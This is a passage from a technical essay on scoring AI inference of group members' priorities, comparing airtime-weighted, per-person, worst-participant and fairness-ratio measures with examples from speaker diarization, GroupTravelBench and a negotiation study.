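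| Top-1 accuracy | By person (macro) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

When participants are weighted by airtime, System A leads by 12.5 points on pairwise accuracy. When they are weighted equally, the systems tie, because each puts 21 of the 30 pairs in the right order. On top-1 accuracy, switching from airtime to equal weights reverses the ranking. System A finds the first priority of the three members who talk most, and System B finds everyone's except Ana's. System A also leads in average tau by airtime, 0.717 to 0.467, and the systems tie at 0.40 by person.

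### The gap is a covariance

The difference between the airtime-weighted and macro averages has a simple form. The airtime shares add up to 1, so the average share is 1/n, and

Σaᵢsᵢ − (1/n) × Σsᵢ = Σ(aᵢ − 1/n)sᵢ

The deviations aᵢ − 1/n add up to zero. Subtracting the macro average s̄ from every score therefore leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ(aᵢ − 1/n)(sᵢ − s̄) = n × cov(a, s)

The covariance, cov(a, s), is the average product of the two deviations. It is positive when people with more airtime tend to have higher scores. Much statistical software computes covariance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, in which case the multiplier is also n − 1. The calculation for System A's pairwise accuracy follows.

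| Member | Airtime share minus 0.20 | Score minus 0.70 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.060 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.013 |
| Chen | −0.05 | 0.133 | −0.007 |
| Dana | −0.10 | 0.133 | −0.013 |
| Eli | −0.15 | −0.700 | 0.105 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.158 |

The sum matches 0.858 − 0.70, and Eli accounts for two thirds of that gap.

A positive gap means that the system does better on talkative people than on quiet ones, and the size of the gap is the number of points this adds to the airtime-weighted score. A negative gap means the reverse. System B's gap on top-1 accuracy is −0.20 because it misses the first priority of only one person, the one who talks most. The gap differs from the correlation between airtime and score. On pairwise accuracy, that correlation is slightly higher for System B (0.77) than for System A (0.68), yet System B's gap is only 0.033 because its scores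 hardly vary from person to person.

A small gap is weak reassurance. Each person's contribution to it depends on how far their airtime is from the average, so a badly misread person with average airtime contributes nothing. If the members had spoken for 30, 20, 20, 10 and 20% of the meeting, with Eli now at 20%, System A's prediction for him would be just as wrong, but the gap would fall from 0.158 to 0.017. The gap is also zero if a system misreads everyone equally. Gaps can cancel across conversations if the system predicts better for talkative people in one meeting and for quiet people in the next. Even a large gap doesn't show whether Eli's silence or his unusual priorities caused the error. Separating these causes requires another analysis.

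### How airtime gets in without anyone choosing it

Pooled accuracy and the macro average agree for the committee because every member has six items. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the same two formulas for medical data, where one patient may supply many recordings. They advise reporting both averages, labelled, whenever people supply different numbers of recordings. In one of their teaching examples, 30 people supply 20 recordings each. Both averages are 71%, but individual scores range from 50% to 95%, so agreement between the averages does not show how evenly the system performs across people.

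When the item counts differ, the covariance identity needs only a small change. For any set of weights,

weighted average − simple average = cov(weight, score) / average weight

If the weights are airtime shares, their average is 1/n, which gives the earlier formula. If they are item counts, the left side is pooled accuracy minus the macro average.

Participants usually have different numbers of items when the evaluator builds the items from the transcript. Suppose an annotator marks 100 statements in the committee meeting, and the system has to identify which issue the speaker was defending in each. If the number of statements is proportional to airtime, 40 are Ana's and 5 are Eli's. If System A is also as accurate on each person's statements as on their issue pairs, its pooled accuracy is 0.858. This equals the airtime-weighted score, though the evaluator may not have intended to weight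 anyone.

Sensible exclusions can also give some participants more weight than others. Lim and colleagues left out the cases in the restaurant chats where annotators found no reason for a friend's view. If the evaluator then averages over the remaining cases, a friend who explained their view of six restaurants counts six times as much as one who explained a single view. Averaging within each person first, then across people, avoids this.

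Dropping refusals causes a worse distortion. If System A had declined to rank Eli's priorities and the evaluator had left him out, System A's macro average would have risen from 0.70 to 0.875. Systems are most likely to decline when evidence is thin, so dropping refusals tends to remove quiet people from the score. Treating a refusal as a set of predicted ties, with half credit for each pair, gives Eli a score of 0.5 and System A an average of 0.80. This rightly remains above the 0.70 that System A earned by reversing Eli's order.

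### Speaker diarization: errors by time and errors by speaker

Speech researchers have faced the same choice in speaker diarization, the task of working out who spoke when in a recording. Their standard measure since 2003 has been the diarization error rate, or DER:

DER = (false alarm + missed speech + speaker error) / total speech time

False alarm is time when the system reports a speaker but nobody is speaking, missed speech is time when someone is speaking but the system reports nobody, and speaker error is time that the system assigns to the wrong person. Every second has equal weight, so each person's weight is proportional to how long they talk.

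Ryant, Church and colleagues (2019), in *The Second DIHARD Diarization Challenge*, a competition on difficult recordings, added a second measure called the Jaccard error rate, or JER. The scorer first pairs each real speaker with at most one of the speakers the system found, choosing the pairing that fits best. For each real speaker i,

JERᵢ = (FAᵢ + Mᵢ) / Uᵢ

and JER = (1/n) × ΣJERᵢ. Here FAᵢ is the time that the system wrongly credits to speaker i, Mᵢ is the part of speaker i's own speech that it fails to credit to them, and Uᵢ is all the time during which speaker i is talking according to either the system or the correct annotation. A speaker with no partner in the system's output gets an error of 1.

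To compare DER and JER, suppose the committee's members talk for exactly 60 minutes without interrupting each other, Ana for 24 of them and Eli for 3. If the system credits three of Ana's minutes to Ben and makes no other mistake, DER is 3/60, or 5%. Ana's own error is 3/24 and Ben's is 3/21, so JER is 5.4%. If the system instead credits all three of Eli's minutes to Ana, DER is again 5%. But Eli is now missing from the transcript and has an error of 1, and Ana's error is 3/27, so JER is 22.2%.

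Real systems show the same divergence. *UWB-NTIS Speaker Diarization System for the DIHARD II 2019 Challenge* (2019) compares its own system with one built from the Kaldi speech toolkit. In *Microsoft Speaker Diarization System for the VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2020*, Xiao, Kanda and colleagues (2020) report several versions of the system that won a contest on YouTube recordings.

| Recordings | System | DER | JER |
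|---|---|---|---|
| DIHARD II | UWB-NTIS | 24.59% | 49.63% |
| DIHARD II | Kaldi | 25.17% | 54.94% |
| YouTube, development set | Microsoft, 4-second minimum | 5.04% | 23.97% |
| YouTube, development set | Microsoft, 2.5-second minimum | 4.91% | 19.90% |
| YouTube, test set | Microsoft, third entry | 8.08% | 17.78% |
| YouTube, test set | Microsoft, fourth entry | 6.23% | 21.52% |

The first pair of systems is nearly tied by time but five points apart by speaker. The second pair shows how a time-weighted score can hide the effect of a design decision. Microsoft's system groups stretches of speech that sound alike and accepts a group as a separate speaker only if it exceeds a minimum length. It then assigns most of the shorter groups to the accepted speakers. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the main speakers at the expense of minor ones. When they lowered the minimum from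 4 to 2.5 seconds and adjusted one other grouping threshold, JER fell by four points but DER fell by only about a tenth of a point, so a team that looked only at DER would have had little reason to make these changes.

In the last pair, DER and JER give opposite rankings. The fourth entry won the contest, which ranked teams by DER, but the same team's third entry had the lower JER. It isn't certain that the improvement in DER came with worse results for minor speakers. The fourth entry had beaten the third on both measures on the development set, and the team couldn't find out why the test results differed because submissions were limited.

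Comparing two systems on the same measure is safer than subtracting a system's DER from its JER. The two formulas differ in more than their weights, because JER counts a misattributed minute against both the person who lost it and the person who gained it. If two people each talk for 30 minutes and the system swaps three minutes of each, DER is 10% and JER is 18%, even though both people have the same airtime and the same error, so a large difference is normal. The baseline system in the 2019 challenge had a DER of 25.99% and a JER of 59.51% when it received the correct speech boundaries. A year later, the figures in *The Third DIHARD Diarization Challenge* (Ryant, Singh and colleagues, 2020) were 20.65% and 47.74%. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports 44.71% and 84.24% for a newer system, and attributes the high JER to noise, rapid turn-taking and overlapping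 speech, not to quiet speakers.

According to Ryant, Church and colleagues (2020), in *Third DIHARD Challenge Evaluation Plan*, JER also ignores speech that the system credits to speakers with no real counterpart. DER can exceed 500% on such recordings, while JER never exceeds 100%. A macro average over the committee would have the same weakness, because reporting priorities for a nonexistent sixth member would not change any of the five scores.

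A third measure counts utterances rather than seconds or speakers. In *The Conversational Short-phrase Speaker Diarization (CSSD) Task*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) objected that time-based scores neglect short phrases that matter to the meaning. Their conversational DER (CDER) is the number of mistakes divided by the number of utterances. The scorer first merges a person's successive utterances if nobody else spoke in between, then counts a mistake when the system's version of an utterance overlaps too little with the real one or has no real counterpart.

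On the test recordings, their baseline system had a CDER of 28.2% and a DER of 19.90%. The DER was 7.96% under a common convention that leaves out a quarter of a second on either side of every speech boundary. This convention excludes a half-second "no" from the score completely.

CDER is a pooled score with utterances as items, so a one-word objection counts as much as a speech. This helps someone like Eli if he speaks briefly but often, but not if he speaks only twice, because someone who takes twenty turns still counts ten times as much. The recordings in this task had only two speakers each, so the results do not show how CDER behaves in a group.

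The time-weighted score remains the standard, as Horiguchi, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) note in *Diarization Error Decomposition Under Pause Annotation Ambiguity*. *From Modular to End-to-End Speaker Diarization* (2024) recommends looking at JER when some speakers dominate a recording but all of them are relevant. Most meetings in which an AI has to infer people's priorities fit that description.

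### Equal weight for people or for conversations

With more than one conversation, the evaluator must also choose whether to weight each person or each conversation equally. Suppose a system has a macro average of 0.9 on a two-person call and 0.6 in an eight-person meeting. If each person counts equally, the overall score is (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.6)/10 = 0.66. If each conversation counts equally, it is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75.

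In general, let S_c be the macro average in conversation c, n_c the number of participants and C the number of conversations. Then

Average per person = Σn_cS_c / Σn_c

Average per conversation = (1/C) × ΣS_c

The same identity applies, with group size as the weight. The covariance of size and score is −0.45 and the average size is 5, so the size-weighted average is 0.09 lower than the average that weights conversations equally. Whenever a system does worse in larger groups, weighting conversations equally gives the higher average.

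Pooling all the items also gives more weight to conversations with more issues, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of issues. With five issues on the call and six in the meeting, there are 20 items from the call and 120 from the meeting, and pooled accuracy is 90/140, or 0.64. Weighting by word counts across all conversations would similarly let the longest meetings dominate the average. An evaluator who wants airtime weights should compute the shares within each conversation and then combine the conversations.

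Weighting people equally shows how well a typical user fares, while a buyer who wants to know how a typical meeting will go should weight conversations equally. When people attend several conversations, "per person" can mean averaging over people or over memberships, with one membership for each person in each conversation. In the group chats of *When Should AI Chime In?*, for example, an average over memberships would count some people more than once. Averaging each person's scores across their conversations first gives everyone equal weight. It also merges meetings in which the same person was talkative with others in which they were quiet, so the evaluator should keep the separate rows for each conversation.

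### GroupTravelBench pools within a group and averages over groups

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which both choices matter. An AI agent plans a trip in a group chat with two to six simulated travellers. The 650 tasks are based on real user profiles, places and ticket prices, and the groups range from couples to three-generation families.

Each traveller has a hidden table of preferences that covers budget, transport, hotels, daily pace, sights and food. Most entries have one of four strengths: must, prefer, avoid or reject. The traveller's opening message reveals only one to three of them. After that, the simulated travellers reveal preferences only when the agent addresses them or when a plan conflicts with something they feel strongly about. They sometimes agree to a compromise, and the benchmark then updates the table of correct answers, so the agent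 also has to track changes of mind.

At the end, the benchmark compares the agent's own table for each traveller with the updated one:

Preference completeness = 100 × Σcollectedᵢ / Σpossibleᵢ

The sums run over the members of one group. "Possible" is the number of preferences traveller i has, and "collected" is the number the agent recorded correctly. The benchmark then averages this score over tasks, so it pools items within each group and gives every group equal weight.

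Nine language models each attempted every task three times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered 64.0% of the preferences, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Max tied for second at 31.0%, and the two weakest models recovered 18%. Longer conversations do not explain the lead, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 7.3 rounds of discussion and GPT-5.1 averaged 8.9. Developers have released stronger models since, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best AI can do now. The measure is also lenient, because it counts only the preferences that the agent found and does not penalize wrong extra entries in the agent's table.

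DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 76% in groups of two to 57% in groups of six, so averaging over people gives a different result from averaging over groups. Scores for the sizes in between are not published. Assuming the score falls linearly with group size, the number of tasks at each size gives an average of 64.6% per task, close to the reported 64.0%, and the average per person would be about 62.5%. The two-point difference is small compared with the model's lead over the others, but it could change the ranking of models with closer scores.

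Pooling within a group hides more. A traveller has about 23 preferences on average, so a group of four has about 92, and an agent that recovers 59 of them scores 64%. It might have found 15, 15, 15 and 14 preferences for the four travellers, or 23, 20, 14 and 2, in which case it learned almost nothing about the fourth beyond the opening message. The second pattern is easy to produce because the travellers wait for questions and the agent decides whom to ask, so a quiet participant in this benchmark is often someone the agent rarely questioned.

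A macro average would not reveal the neglected traveller either, because with 23 preferences each it would also be 64%. The macro and pooled averages can differ only when some members have longer lists than others, because pooling gives those members more weight. Only the four separate scores identify the fourth traveller as the neglected one. Cheng and colleagues report completeness by group size but not by member, although their formula already contains each member's count. The benchmark's separate fairness ratio compares how well the finished itinerary suits each traveller, not how well the agent understood them.

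### "Macro" needs a definition

Some evaluations ask an AI to list what a participant cares about without ranking it. The usual score is then F1, which combines precision (P, the share of listed concerns that are right) and recall (R, the share of the person's real concerns that appear on the list). For one person, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). "Macro F1" can then mean either of two formulas:

Average of F1 scores = (1/n) × Σ 2PᵢRᵢ / (Pᵢ + Rᵢ)

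F1 of averages = 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

Here P̄ and R̄ are the average precision and recall. Suppose one participant has five concerns and the AI lists only one of them, so P = 1 and R = 0.2. Another has a single concern, and the AI lists it along with four wrong ones, so P = 0.2 and R = 1. Both have an F1 of 0.33, so the first formula gives 0.33. Average precision and recall are both 0.6, so the second gives 0.60. The AI served neither person well, and the second score is misleadingly high because one person's high precision makes up for the other's low precision.

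Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, compared the two formulas for averaging over classes, such as the categories in a labelling task. They proved that the second is never lower than the first, that the difference can reach 0.5, and that the two can rank systems differently. They recommend the first formula and ask researchers to at least state which one they used.

Stating what the average runs over is just as important. In most published work, "macro" means equal weight for each class. In a group conversation, the classes might be the issues, so a macro score would give Topic the same weight as Cost even if people rarely mentioned Topic. That would not give Eli more weight unless the evaluator also averaged over people. Opitz found that researchers often choose a macro score because their data are "imbalanced" without explaining what they expect the score to correct. "Average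 over participants of each participant's F1" is longer than "macro F1" but unambiguous.

### The case for weighting by airtime

Airtime weighting suits systems that use their inferences every time someone speaks. An assistant that tailors each reply to the speaker's main priority will answer Ana far more often than Eli. If replies are proportional to airtime, 85% of System A's replies go to people whose first priority it has right, compared with 60% of System B's. The macro average would still favour System B, even though it makes more mistakes in use. Similarly, DER measures how much of the speech in a transcript has the wrong name on it, or none.

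Equal weights can also lower an AI's score for wrong guesses about people who barely spoke and may have revealed nothing. This is a fair concern, but the number of preference statements in the record is a better guide than airtime to how much evidence the AI had. An evaluator can use that count to report separately on people who revealed something and people who did not, without reducing anyone's weight.

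The weakest argument for weighting by airtime is that people who talk more care more, so airtime can serve as a measure of stakes. The studies of video chats and health care discussions found that talkativeness is partly a habit, and a habit doesn't vary with how much someone has to lose in a particular meeting. If the weights should depend on stakes, the evaluator needs to measure stakes directly.

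Unlike a stream of replies, a meeting summary or a proposed compromise is produced once, for everyone. If the AI gets a member's priorities backwards, that member is no less affected for having said little, so the macro average is the better starting point. If the evaluator also has a reason to report the airtime-weighted score, printing the two side by side adds only one number and shows gaps like System A's 0.158.

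## The worst-served participant

Giving every participant equal weight leaves Systems A and B tied at a pairwise accuracy of 0.70, although they treat the committee very differently. System A's lowest score is 0, for Eli, whose order it reversed. System B's lowest is 0.667, which it gets for four of the five members. Worst-participant accuracy is the lowest score of any participant in a conversation:

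Worst-participant accuracy = min sᵢ

System B is clearly better on this measure. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that researchers who study recommendations for groups call it "least misery". *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies it to AI-written statements of a group's common view, scoring each by how well it fits the least satisfied member.

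A minimum works best on a score with several possible values. On top-1 accuracy, both systems have a minimum of 0, because each misses at least one member's first priority. When every score is 0 or 1, the minimum is 1 only if the system is right about everyone, so its average over many conversations is the share in which the system misread nobody. That share is easy to explain, but it falls quickly as groups grow. If a system finds each person's first priority 80% of the time, independently, it gets everyone right in 64% of two-person conversations and 17% of eight-person ones. Minimums from groups of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

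### One meeting, the whole dataset or a percentile

With more than one conversation, an evaluator can average the lowest score from each conversation, take the single lowest score in the dataset, or report a low percentile of all participants' scores. If s_ic is participant i's score in conversation c and C is the number of conversations, the average is

Mean of conversation minimums = (1/C) × Σ_c min_i s_ic

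Suppose a system reads 20 five-person meetings. It gets five of six pairs right for nearly everyone, but in some meetings it gets one member's order exactly backwards.

| Measure | One member reversed in 1 meeting of 20 | One member reversed in 9 meetings of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of conversation minimums | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Dataset minimum | 0 | 0 |
| 10th percentile of participants | 0.83 | 0.83 |

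The dataset minimum is the same for one failure as for nine, and adding conversations can never raise it. Nine failures among 100 people don't change the 10th percentile either, because they are less than a tenth of the scores. A system could reverse one person's priorities in almost half of all five-person meetings without lowering the 10th percentile. Only the mean of conversation minimums reflects how often a system badly misreads somebody in a meeting, although scores that are low by chance also reduce it.

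If the same people meet repeatedly, the result depends on whether the evaluator first averages each person's scores across meetings or first takes the minimum in each meeting. Suppose a system scores 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben in one meeting, and the reverse in the next. The minimum is 0 in both meetings, so the mean of the minimums is 0. Averaging first gives each person 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for averaging first when training an AI to serve several objectives fairly. That makes sense if a good meeting can make up for a bad one. If each meeting settles something permanently, the evaluator should take the minimums first.

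### Worst groups and worst users in machine learning

Machine learning researchers began using these measures after finding models that did well on average but badly on particular groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) used bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard model averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background, was 60.0%. The model was almost perfect on every group in the training data, so the weakness appeared only on new images.

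*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten tests where the training and test data differ in realistic ways, and it includes worst-group scores. In one test, a model identifies buildings and land use in satellite images. A standard model trained on images from before 2013 reached 53.0% accuracy on images from 2016 onwards. Its accuracy was 32.3% for Africa and ranged from 55.4% to 59.1% for the other four regions.

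The low score for Africa would have been hard to predict. On images from the training years, the same model got 69.1% for Africa, well above its results for Asia, Europe and the Americas. Having few training images didn't reliably predict a low score either, since Oceania also had few and got the highest accuracy on the later images. An evaluator of group conversations should likewise take the minimum score over all participants, not only the quiet ones who seem most likely to be misread.

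Another WILDS test reports the 10th percentile of accuracy across individual users. The model predicts star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews by 1,334 reviewers who were not in the training data, with 75 reviews from each. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, and the 10th percentile was 53.8%. If the model had been equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. A percentile suits this task because the reviewers aren't divided into smaller groups that each have a worst-served member.

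Koh and colleagues warn that some reviewers may write text that gives little indication of their rating. A low score may then reflect how little the person revealed, and the same may be true for someone who hardly spoke in a meeting.

### Between the average and the minimum

The minimum depends on only one person's score, but several other measures also use the next-lowest scores. Let s₍₁₎ be the lowest score in the group, s₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on up to s₍ₙ₎.

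Mean of the worst k = (1/k) × (s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎)

The two worst-served committee members average (0 + 0.833)/2 = 0.417 for System A and 0.667 for System B. For larger populations, k is usually set as a fraction of the people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for example, tests models of individual users' preferences by their mean accuracy on the worst 10%, 20% and 50% of users. In a group of five, any fraction up to 20% gives the lowest individual score, because one person is a fifth of the group.

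*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) suggests basing the fraction on the size of the smallest group that the system ought to serve well. If that size is hard to decide, the evaluator can set an acceptable score and find the smallest fraction of worst-served members whose average reaches it. With an acceptable score of 0.6, System B passes on its single worst-served member, while System A passes only when the average covers its worst four, which gives 0.625.

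The evaluator has to average each person's items before looking for the worst scores. Both systems got 9 of the committee's 30 pairs wrong, so the worst 30% of items average 0 for both systems, regardless of whose items they were.

A generalised mean uses every score but gives low ones more influence. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use this version:

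Generalised mean = [(1/n) × Σ sᵢ^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

The evaluator chooses α, which is 0 or more. At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as α grows, the result approaches the minimum. At α = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) replaces it.

Another option is to weight people by their position in the sorted list:

Rank-weighted mean = w₁s₍₁₎ + w₂s₍₂₎ + … + wₙs₍ₙ₎

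The weights add up to 1 and never increase from the lowest score to the highest. Economists call this kind of weighted sum a generalised Gini welfare function. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on s₍₁₎ gives the minimum. The table uses weights of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

| Measure | System A | System B | Effect of a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro average | 0.70 | 0.70 | Counts like any other score |
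| Generalised mean, α = 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.699 | Lowers the result more than in the average |
| Rank-weighted mean | 0.567 | 0.678 | Gets the largest weight |
| Mean of the worst two | 0.417 | 0.667 | Counts for half |
| Generalised mean, α = 1 | 0 | 0.697 | Makes the result 0 |
| Generalised mean, α = 2 | 0 | 0.694 | Makes the result 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.667 | Makes the result 0 |

Generalised means with α of 1 or more are awkward near zero. If System A had got one of Eli's six pairs right, its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to 0.63, while its minimum would have risen only to 0.17. Replacing the zero with a small number does not help much, because the result then depends on the number chosen. Using 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.36, and using 0.001 gives 0.23. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) uses a plain sum of people's welfare partly because one person at zero forces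 both the product and the minimum to zero. It concedes that a plain sum treats a population with half its people at 0 and half at 1 the same as one where everyone is at 0.5.

Kendall's tau causes another problem for generalised means because it can be negative. If the AI reversed two participants' orders, each would have a tau of −1, but their product would be positive. Generalised means therefore need a score that cannot be negative, such as pairwise accuracy. The minimum, the mean of the worst k and the rank-weighted mean all work with tau.

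An evaluator can also compare two systems from the lowest score upward. The system with the higher lowest score wins. If the lowest scores are equal, even if both are zero, the evaluator compares the next-lowest scores, and continues until the two systems differ. System B beats System A at the first step, 0.667 to 0. This method ranks systems but doesn't produce a score that can be averaged across conversations, so over many meetings the evaluator can only count wins. It also lets a tiny difference between low scores outweigh large differences between higher ones.

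The choice among these measures may matter less in practice than it does for the committee. Bakker and colleagues had small groups of British participants write opinions on political questions, and a language model drafted statements that the group might all accept. A second model predicted each person's agreement with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest generalised mean of these predictions. In a separate experiment, they compared different values of α and found no reliable difference in the average or lowest agreement that participants reported. Drafts that suit the group on average may often suit its least satisfied member too, or the predictions may have been too rough to show which drafts do.

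### Gaps and ratios

A system can serve everyone badly and still look fair if fairness is measured by how far apart the best-served and worst-served people are. The gap is the highest score minus the lowest, and the ratio is the lowest divided by the highest. For the committee, System B does better on both, with a gap of 0.167 and a ratio of 0.8, against 1 and 0 for System A. But a system that got only two of six pairs right for every member would have a perfect gap of 0 and a perfect ratio of 1, while doing worse than random guessing for everyone.

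These measures can also improve when a system gets worse. If System B got one more of Ana's pairs wrong, it would score 0.667 for all five members. The gap would close and the ratio would rise to 1, although the system would serve Ana worse and nobody better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They argue that many fairness methods lead to it by measuring only the disparity between groups, and propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead. If the committee's standard were four of six pairs correct, System B would meet it for all five members and System A for four.

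GroupTravelBench, the trip-planning test, has a fairness score of this kind:

Group fairness = 100 × min uᵢ / max uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the utility of the finished itinerary to traveller i. A plan earns 2 points for each of the traveller's musts that it includes and 1 point for each milder preference. It loses 2 points for including something the traveller rejects and 1 for something they would rather avoid. Fairness is 100 if two travellers get 1 point each, but only 50 if they get 12 and 6, even though both are much better off in the second case.

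The ratio also depends on how many wishes each traveller has. If one traveller has 20 wishes, another has 10 of the same strength, and the plan grants them all, fairness is only 50. The ratio is meaningless when utilities are negative, since two travellers at −6 and −2 would give a fairness of 300. It is undefined when the best-served traveller has a utility of 0.

Across nine models, fairness ranged only from 41.7 to 54.2, while the share of travellers' preferences that the models recovered ranged from 18% to 64%. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recovered 18% and scored 48.6 on fairness. GPT-5.1 recovered 31% and produced itineraries with higher average utility, but scored slightly lower on fairness, at 48.1.

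Fairness fell from about 75 in groups of two to about 35 in groups of six. Cheng and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of coordinating more people. Part of it comes from the formula, because a larger group is more likely to include both a very low and a very high utility. If utilities were spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, whatever the group size, the ratio would average 50 in groups of two and 17 in groups of six.

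Utility measures the itinerary, so even a better formula would not show which participants the agent had misunderstood. An agent that learned almost nothing could propose a bland trip that suits everyone about equally, and an agent that understood everyone might still have to disappoint someone. The right figure would be the lowest preference completeness in each group.

### Errors for each party in a six-way negotiation

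*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports errors separately for each participant, so a reader can see whose priorities were estimated least accurately. Six AI agents negotiate over a new sports park, playing the company proposing it, the Department of Tourism, an environmental league, a labour union, neighbouring cities and the mayor. The negotiation covers five issues with three to five options each, 19 options in all. Every option is worth a private number of points to each party, and a party's favourite options on the five issues add up to 100. The parties propose deals and explain them over 24 rounds, and the company's agent estimates what each option is worth to each of the other five parties.

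The study compares three ways to make these estimates. The offers-only method starts with hypotheses about a party that combine 120 possible orders of the issues with 720 patterns of preference among the options. It assumes that parties demand less as time runs out, so after each offer it gives more weight to the hypotheses under which the deal is worth about what the party should be demanding at that stage. In the direct method, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, states the points.

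The combined method adds the parties' words to the offers-only method. GPT-4.1 turns what each party says into signals, such as a preference for one issue or opposition to one option. If a hypothesis gives an issue a third of the total weight, it predicts a one-in-three chance that a signal of preference for an issue will name that one. The update for a hypothesis h is then

P(h | deal, words) ∝ P(deal | h) × P(words | h) × P(h)

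This treats deals and words as independent once h is known, and assumes that the parties broadly tell the truth.

The scores are mean squared errors, so the party with the highest score is the worst served. The last row shows the error from guessing 10 points for every option without knowing anything about any party. This row is not from the study.

| Method | Mayor | Cities | Union | Tourism | Environment | Average |
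|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 159 | 217 | 120 | 99 | 201 | 159 |
| Direct | 167 | 238 | 185 | 96 | 129 | 163 |
| Offers only | 112 | 232 | 155 | 120 | 324 | 189 |
| Guessing 10 every time | 125 | 262 | 175 | 115 | 269 | 189 |

The combined and direct methods have similar average errors, at 159 and 163. Their largest errors are 217 and 238, both for the cities. The offers-only method has an average error of 189 and a largest error of 324, for the environmental league. Konishi and colleagues describe the combined method as more balanced across parties, and the raw errors support this.

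But squared errors can't be compared directly between parties whose points are spread differently. The environmental league cares about only two issues, where its favourite options are worth 45 and 55 points, and gives 0 to everything else. The Department of Tourism spreads its points more evenly. The same uninformed guess therefore has an error of 269 for the league and 115 for the department.

Dividing each error by the error of the constant guess puts the parties on a common scale, where a score above 1 is worse than the constant guess. The worst case is now the mayor for the combined method (1.27) and the direct method (1.34), and still the environmental league for the offers-only method (1.20). The offers-only method had the highest raw error but now has the mildest worst case. Every method does worse than the constant guess for at least one party. The offers-only method is no better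 than the constant guess even on average, and its error for the environmental league is the same as if it had estimated 0 for every option.

These comparisons cover only one scenario and assume that each published error averages equally over all 19 options. Raw errors show how many points an agent may misjudge when it proposes a deal, and a party with concentrated interests has more at stake on a single issue. Relative errors show whether the agent learned anything about that party. An evaluator who reports a worst case in squared errors should give both raw and relative errors.

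The worst case matters in this negotiation because a deal needs only five of the six parties, as long as they include the company and the Department of Tourism. The company's agent can therefore succeed while leaving out a party whose priorities it misread. Still, the combined method reached unanimous deals more often than the other methods did.

### The cost to everyone else

A minimum ignores every participant except the worst-served one. Suppose that, in a group of five, one system gets three of Eli's six pairs right and every pair right for the other four members, while another gets four of six right for every member. The second system has the higher minimum, 0.667 to 0.5, although the first is better for four of the five people and has a macro average of 0.90 against 0.667. Comparing scores from the lowest upward also ranks the second system higher, which is just as questionable. The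 mean of the two lowest scores ranks the first system higher, 0.75 to 0.667, which is a good reason to use it in groups of five or more.

Helping the worst-served need not hurt the others much. Sagawa and colleagues also trained models to do well on their worst group, and stopped training early to keep the models from memorising the data. On a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 25.0% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.8%. Across all three tasks, average accuracy fell by one to three points. Koh and colleagues found that the same approach failed on the Amazon reviews, where it lowered average accuracy from 71.9% to 70.0% and 10th-percentile accuracy from 53.8% to 53.3%.

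The objection is strongest when a minimum replaces the average, but a report can give both. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), on collecting preferences from people who disagree, reports mean and tail utility in adjacent columns. In that format, the committee's results are a mean of 0.70 and a minimum of 0 for System A, and a mean of 0.70 and a minimum of 0.667 for System B.

A wrong guess about someone who revealed nothing can also lower the minimum more than the average, so half credit for refusals matters more here. If System A had declined to rank Eli's priorities, that credit would have raised its minimum by 0.5 but its macro average by only 0.10.

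## Sampling error in per-participant scores

The minimum score also tends to understate how well the system infers the priorities of the participant it serves worst. Most participants supply only a handful of items, so their scores vary by chance, even if they spoke a lot, and the lowest score is likely to be one that chance has lowered.

### How far luck lowers the minimum

Suppose a system's true accuracy is 0.80 for every participant, meaning that it would get 80% right over an unlimited number of items. The evaluator scores it on ten independent items per person. The number right for one person, X, follows the binomial distribution:

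P(X = k) = 10!/(k!(10 − k)!) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ

The lowest of n people has at least k items right only if all n of them do, which has probability P(X ≥ k)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities for k from 1 to 10 gives the average of the lowest count:

Expected lowest count = Σ P(X ≥ k)ⁿ

Suppose the system's true accuracy is 0.80 for each person in a group of five, and each person is scored on ten items. The system gets at least eight items right for a given person with probability 0.678, but for all five people with probability only 0.143. The lowest of the five scores averages 6.49 out of ten, or about 0.65, even though the system is equally accurate for everyone.

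| People in the conversation | Expected minimum, 10 items each | Expected minimum, 40 items each |
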